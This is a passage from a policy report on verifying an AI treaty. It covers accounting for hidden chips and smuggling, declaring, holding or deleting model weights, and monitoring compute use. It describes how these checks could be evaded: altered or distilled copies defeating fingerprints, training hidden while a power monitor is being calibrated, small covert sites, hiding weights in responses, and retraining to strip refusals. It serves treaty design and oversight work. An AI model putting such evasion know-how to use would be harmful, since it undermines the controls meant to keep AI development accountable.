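The declare-or-hide rule gives a rough test of the sequence. Suppose the values are those from the missile example, and the state believes the promised reward has only a 0.5 chance of arriving. It will declare honestly if it expects at least a 0.46 chance of discovery, or 0.41 if it can seal the inventory and open it in thirds. Suppose also that half of all inquiries into a real gap find the chips. With a typical record error of 1 per cent, the chance of discovery is 0.25, and the state hides its chips with or without the seal. With an error of half a per cent, the chance is 0.49, and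 it declares them either way. In this example, the outcome depends on the accuracy of the sales records. The seal would matter more for a state that feared attack more.

### How time changes the value of hidden chips

The value of hidden AI chips changes over time, whereas a missile hidden today will do roughly the same damage in three years. Hidden chips become a smaller share of the world's computing power as companies install newer ones, but improved algorithms allow the same chips to train more capable models.

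Suppose a tenth of the 20,000 chips fail each year, the declared stock's total computing capacity doubles each year, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result each year. After three years the hidden chips' capacity has fallen from 2 per cent of the declared stock to

$2\% \times \dfrac{0.9^3}{2^3} \approx 0.18\%$

But the surviving chips can do as much as

$20{,}000 \times 0.9^3 \times 2^3 \approx 117{,}000$

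of them could have done at the start. These rates are invented, and the second figure assumes that the hider can learn about the new algorithms.

If the parties mainly fear falling behind each other, waiting helps, because a state's hidden chips lose most of their competitive value within a few years and it then has less to lose by declaring them. If the parties instead fear that someone will build a model above a fixed level of danger, waiting makes the problem worse, and so do restrictions on declared chips. Once the draft treaty bars a million declared chips from large training runs, the 20,000 hidden chips are the only ones that can do them, just as the ten missiles in the cave became the whole force.

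Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better algorithms to slow this trend, and would let the treaty's technical body lower the training limit. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, the limit would have to fall from $10^{24}$ to an eighth of that after three years to keep the same models out of reach. About 36 H100-class chips could reach the lower limit in 100 days, and inspectors are unlikely ever to keep accounts accurate enough to notice so few.

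### Old stock, smuggling and distributed training

Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they are. They still think governments could find a significant fraction, because few companies made the chips and governments can legally require owners to report them. Records of resale are likely to be poorer than records of first sale. Any chips that governments miss will matter less over time, since AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. Fear of uncounted Soviet missiles also faded as any hidden ones grew old, but unlike those missiles, hidden chips could become more powerful as algorithms improve.

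Smuggling is harder to address. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. That is seven times the gap in the example, and more chips than Nvidia's tracking software now covers. The estimate may be far off, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

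Smuggled chips still appear in the makers' records, under the wrong owner or country. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips and can account for only 3,000, the other 2,000 appear as a gap in Malaysia's total. An agreement between the United States and China alone would miss them, so the accounting has to include the countries the chips pass through. The gap also doesn't show where the chips went. Chips that can report their location would help, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing ones could withstand tampering by a capable state.

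China also makes some AI chips itself, and other governments would have no independent sales records for those. Inspectors could use the factories' equipment and memory supplies to estimate the most chips they could have made, much as inspectors used plant records to estimate South Africa's uranium output. This estimate would have a wider margin of error than a count based on a foreign supplier's serial numbers.

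Distributed training, in which chips at separate sites work on one model, weakens any scheme that exempts small data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Counting chips instead of buildings partly addresses this. At declared sites, inspectors could also limit the data links so that chips can answer users' questions but can't efficiently train a model together. The draft treaty's low threshold is another response, since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's training limit.

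None of these measures restricts undeclared chips, and a few hundred of them would be enough to break the draft treaty's limit. Supply-chain accounting works better for a higher limit. If inspectors can account for 98 per cent of a million H100-class chips, they can be fairly confident that the missing ones have not been used for a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 100 days. They would need other evidence, such as whistleblower reports or intelligence, to be confident that there had been no run of $10^{24}$.

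## Declaring and giving up model weights

Model weights are much easier to hide than chips. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Over a one-gigabit connection, someone could copy the file out of a data centre in a little over two hours. The copy would be exact, and the original would show no sign of the copying.

Most weapons inspection methods therefore don't work for model weights. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know there is one fewer missile, but if they watch an engineer wipe a drive, they learn only about that drive, and other copies of the weights may remain. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a study of how to remove training examples from a model, cautions that deleting data from one store does not show that it is gone from backups, caches or checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training).

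Nobody can take back published weights, because anyone may have downloaded them. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the training limit in their draft treaty, many of them published. They accept that people will keep using these models, but would ban anyone from retraining them with more than $10^{23}$ operations. Requiring owners to give up weights therefore makes sense only for models they have kept private, and it achieves little if a published model is nearly as good.

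### Three duties and the evidence for each

An agreement could require an owner to declare that a model exists, to restrict what it does with the model, or to delete it.

| Evidence | Duty it helps to check | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Declaring | Tamper-evident records tested on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Hash registered at the count date | Declaring; deleting, if an exact copy turns up later | Standard technique, untried between states |
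| Statistical fingerprint | The same, including some altered copies | Tested on published models, but disguise can defeat it |
| Monitored storage | Restricting use | Network device designed but not built |
| Re-running a model's recorded work | Restricting use | Tested on published models |
| Electrical sensors on chips | Restricting training | Tested on one chip |
| Staff reports | All three | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

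None of this evidence can prove a deletion. A staff report or a copy that turns up later can only show that a claimed deletion was false or incomplete.

### Records of training

Training a large model takes a lot of computing, so an undeclared model may leave a gap in the records. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. Inspectors could apply the same method to the period before the count date.

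A developer that ran 50,000 H100-class chips for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed would have performed about $6.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If its logs accounted for 95 per cent of those operations, the rest would be enough to train DeepSeek-R1 about eight times. The logs would have to account for all but 0.6 per cent to rule out even one such training run. Few honest developers could keep logs that complete, since engineers abandon experiments and chips sit idle.

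Records of future training runs could be better. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that adds a signed entry to a chain at every training step. Each entry links a compact code for the weights before the step, the data used and the weights afterwards. The system re-runs randomly chosen steps to check that they give the recorded result. Liu and Sharma tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and in a run with a model of about 2 billion, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The practical version relies on the trainer being unable to tamper with a disguised program on its own machines, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a government. It also has to run from the start of training, so it can't document models that already exist.

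In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer hashes its checkpoints, and a random draw then selects which segments of the run a verifier will repeat. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. Deletion has to wait for the draw because a trainer that could delete checkpoints earlier could destroy the segments that would expose it.

An owner may also have to say how capable a model is without showing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a committed checkpoint reaches a declared level on a set of tasks. The auditor learns neither the weights nor the training data.

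### What a registered hash can and cannot do

A computer reading one gigabyte a second could hash a terabyte of weights in about 17 minutes, so a short declaration window would be enough for finished models. Checkpoints would take longer because there are more of them. The register should also cover the optimiser state, the running averages that training software keeps alongside the weights. As *Unlearning at Scale* points out, two models with identical weights but different optimiser states will develop differently if training continues.

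A registered hash proves that the owner had that exact file on the count date. If inspectors later find a file with the same hash on an undeclared server, they have found a copy. The hash also stops the owner from substituting a weaker model when inspectors test the declared one.

Changing a single number in a model's weights produces a different hash but leaves the model's behavior almost unchanged. Anyone deliberately hiding a copy would make such a change. Honest owners also alter their models, for example by storing the numbers less precisely to make the model cheaper to run, and would have to register each version. A model that was never declared has no hash in the register to match.

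A statistical fingerprint can identify some altered copies of a model. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, sample numbers from fixed positions in a model and compare these and other statistics with those of known models. In a test, their tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and made no false matches. On one measure of similarity to the parent, a compressed copy scored 0.998 and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

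Those 13 models came from developers who had openly documented their origins. Disguised models are harder to trace. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that the same similarity measure almost completely fails after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Bin Adil and Aamir use three other kinds of evidence, but acknowledge that deliberate evasion has defeated fingerprints that researchers thought robust. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. Inspectors also must obtain the suspect file before they can compare it.

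### What the declared chips are running

If an agreement restricts the use of a model, inspectors need to know which weights the declared chips are running. One way to check is to re-run a sample of recorded requests with the registered weights. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that published models gave results identical to the last bit when the weights, type of chip, software and number of requests processed together were the same, except with one kind of routine used with some compressed models. Any mismatch would therefore show that the owner had changed or misreported something.

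The inspector needs access to the weights to do this. Cryptographic proofs can remove that need, but Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that full proofs take hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of parameters. Their method checks only a sample of the calculation and takes milliseconds.

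Repeating recorded work doesn't show what else the chips did. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current during permitted work. A program then flagged any current that looked different from that recording. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors made the reference recording, the monitor could miss later training. The experiment used one small model, so it did not test whether the sensor could tell one set of weights from another.

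Total power use is a weaker check. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing a power meter could fail to rule out. With the meter alone, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, because hidden work can use a faster number format. The tightest set of additional checks reduced this to 0.059 times. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that is still the capacity of 590 chips, and 16 are enough to run a large model.

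### Deleting the weights first or last

Under the most obvious schedule, the owner would list its models and delete them within weeks while inspectors watch. This gives the owner a strong reason to keep a secret backup, because otherwise it would have nothing left if the agreement collapsed. A backup costs almost nothing, and only two or three people may need to know about it.

Early deletion also destroys evidence. Without the weights, inspectors can't repeat parts of the training run or check old outputs against the model that supposedly produced them. They also can't fingerprint the model with a better method invented later. An honest owner could end up unable to answer reasonable questions, as Iraq was after it destroyed missiles without documenting it.

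Under a slower schedule, states would keep the weights until inspectors finish examining the records. No state has tried this, and the periods below are illustrative.

| Time | Deletion first | Deletion last |
|---|---|---|
| Count date | Owner lists its models | Owner declares its training runs and registers hashes of weights, checkpoints and logs |
| First month | Inspectors watch the owner delete the weights | Owner places one copy in joint custody and wipes its working copies |
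| Next two years | Inspectors check whatever records remain | Inspectors repeat parts of training, check old outputs and interview staff |
| End | Owner receives the last reward | Owner receives the last reward, and both sides destroy the copy in custody |

Under joint custody, the owner would encrypt the weights and split the key with the inspectors, so that neither side could decrypt them alone. If the agreement collapsed, the inspectors would have to give the owner their part of the key. Models should be counted as of a past date, because an owner that knew the date in advance could first transfer a model to a foreign partner, as the Soviet Union did with its SS-23 missiles.

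The declare-or-hide rule shows how custody changes the value of a backup. Suppose the agreement has a 0.3 chance of collapsing, the model would be worth 10 to its owner if it did, and secret use in the meantime is worth 1. If the owner has deleted its declared copy, a backup is worth $0.3 \times 10 + 1 = 4$. With the reward and the penalty at 6 each, as before, the owner stays honest if it expects the chance of discovery to be at least $4/16$, or 25 per cent.

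Now suppose custody gives the owner a 90 per cent chance of recovering the model after a collapse. The backup then adds only $0.3 \times 10 \times 0.1 + 1 = 1.3$. If an owner caught with a backup also loses its right to the copy in custody, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to $1.3/16$, or about 8 per cent.

Even an 8 per cent chance of discovery may be hard to reach when the backup is a drive in a safe. Inspectors would depend mainly on people who knew about it. If each of three people had a 2 per cent chance of reporting it each year, the chance of discovery over two years would be $1 - 0.98^6$, or about 11 per cent. That would be enough to deter a hidden backup if the declared weights were in custody, but not if they had been deleted early. At the same reporting rate, a secret project with 300 staff would have a 99.8 per cent chance of exposure within one year, so staff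 reports work better against hidden data centres than against hidden files.

The draft treaty would offer informants and their families asylum and cancel any contract that bars them from speaking. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some of these could also reveal undeclared weights, though Scher considers some of the 28 not yet ready to use.

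After the final deletion, inspectors should keep the hashes and fingerprints. A fingerprint in Bin Adil and Aamir's system is about 1.5 megabytes, which is far too small to rebuild the model from, but it can help inspectors recognise a copy that turns up years later.

### The risk of theft

Joint custody of model weights brings the other side's inspectors close to a file their government might badly want. An owner would soon notice a stolen missile but might never find out that weights had been copied, because the original stays in place.

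A model's weights can leak through its answers to requests. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary responses. Their defence checks whether responses match what the model should have produced. It worked with little overhead in tests on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. A copy in custody doesn't have to answer requests, so it could stay encrypted and offline most of the time.

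The safest place for the encrypted weights file is probably the owner's building. The draft treaty would bar inspectors from taking storage devices or data out of facilities where they monitor training. The same rule could apply to the weights, so inspectors would hold half the decryption key but never the file itself.

The danger comes when both sides decrypt the weights to check them. They would need computers that neither side could have tampered with, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway that would hash all network traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could later choose hashes at random, and the owner would send the corresponding data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If one record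 in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Nobody has built the gateway yet, and it would not stop someone from carrying data out on a drive.

The risk of theft gives an owner little extra reason to keep a backup, since the declared copy is exposed either way. It does give the owner a reason to leave a model off the list altogether. If theft would cost the owner 10 and has probability $t$, the chance of discovery needed to make it declare the model is

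$p \ge \dfrac{1.3 + 10t}{16}$

With early deletion and no risk of theft, the figure is again 25 per cent. Custody does better than early deletion as long as $t$ is below 0.27. These values are invented, but they suggest that custody can be worth some risk of theft, and that poor security could lead to fewer declared models than early deletion would.

Early deletion would still be better for some models. If governments agree that nobody should have a particular model, promising to return it if the agreement collapses would defeat the purpose, and theft of the stored copy could be worse than a hidden backup. Governments could save the training logs and a fingerprint of the model before deleting it.

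### Whether chip controls make hidden weights tolerable

Weights can't be used without chips, so governments might control the chips and stop worrying about hidden files. This would work fairly well against large training runs but much less well against someone who only wants to run a model, because training means processing trillions of words, while answering a question usually takes thousands.

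The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored sites would need about two years for a forbidden training run. But they have a combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model fits with 280 gigabytes to spare. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations per parameter. If the chips reached a tenth of their top speed, they could produce

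$\dfrac{16 \times 0.1 \times 10^{15}}{2 \times 10^{12}} = 800$

tokens per second, or about 70 million a day. They could also retrain the hidden model up to the treaty's $10^{23}$ limit in about 73 days, for example to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests.

Such a site would be very hard to find. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computing to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations come to require less computing. The methods Baker and colleagues propose cover the use of thousands of chips for months, so they would also miss a site this small.

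Chip controls still limit how many copies of a hidden model can run at once. A state with a few dozen chips could not secretly run millions of copies to replace workers or speed up its research, but 16 chips may be enough to run one copy that could help someone design a pathogen or break into a power grid. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that simply running the models of the time did not obviously seem to do much to advance superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since.

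Hidden weights also don't wear out. A hidden model soon loses its advantage while developers keep releasing better ones, but under a treaty that halts progress it could stay near the frontier for decades. Scher and colleagues argue that limits have to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones.
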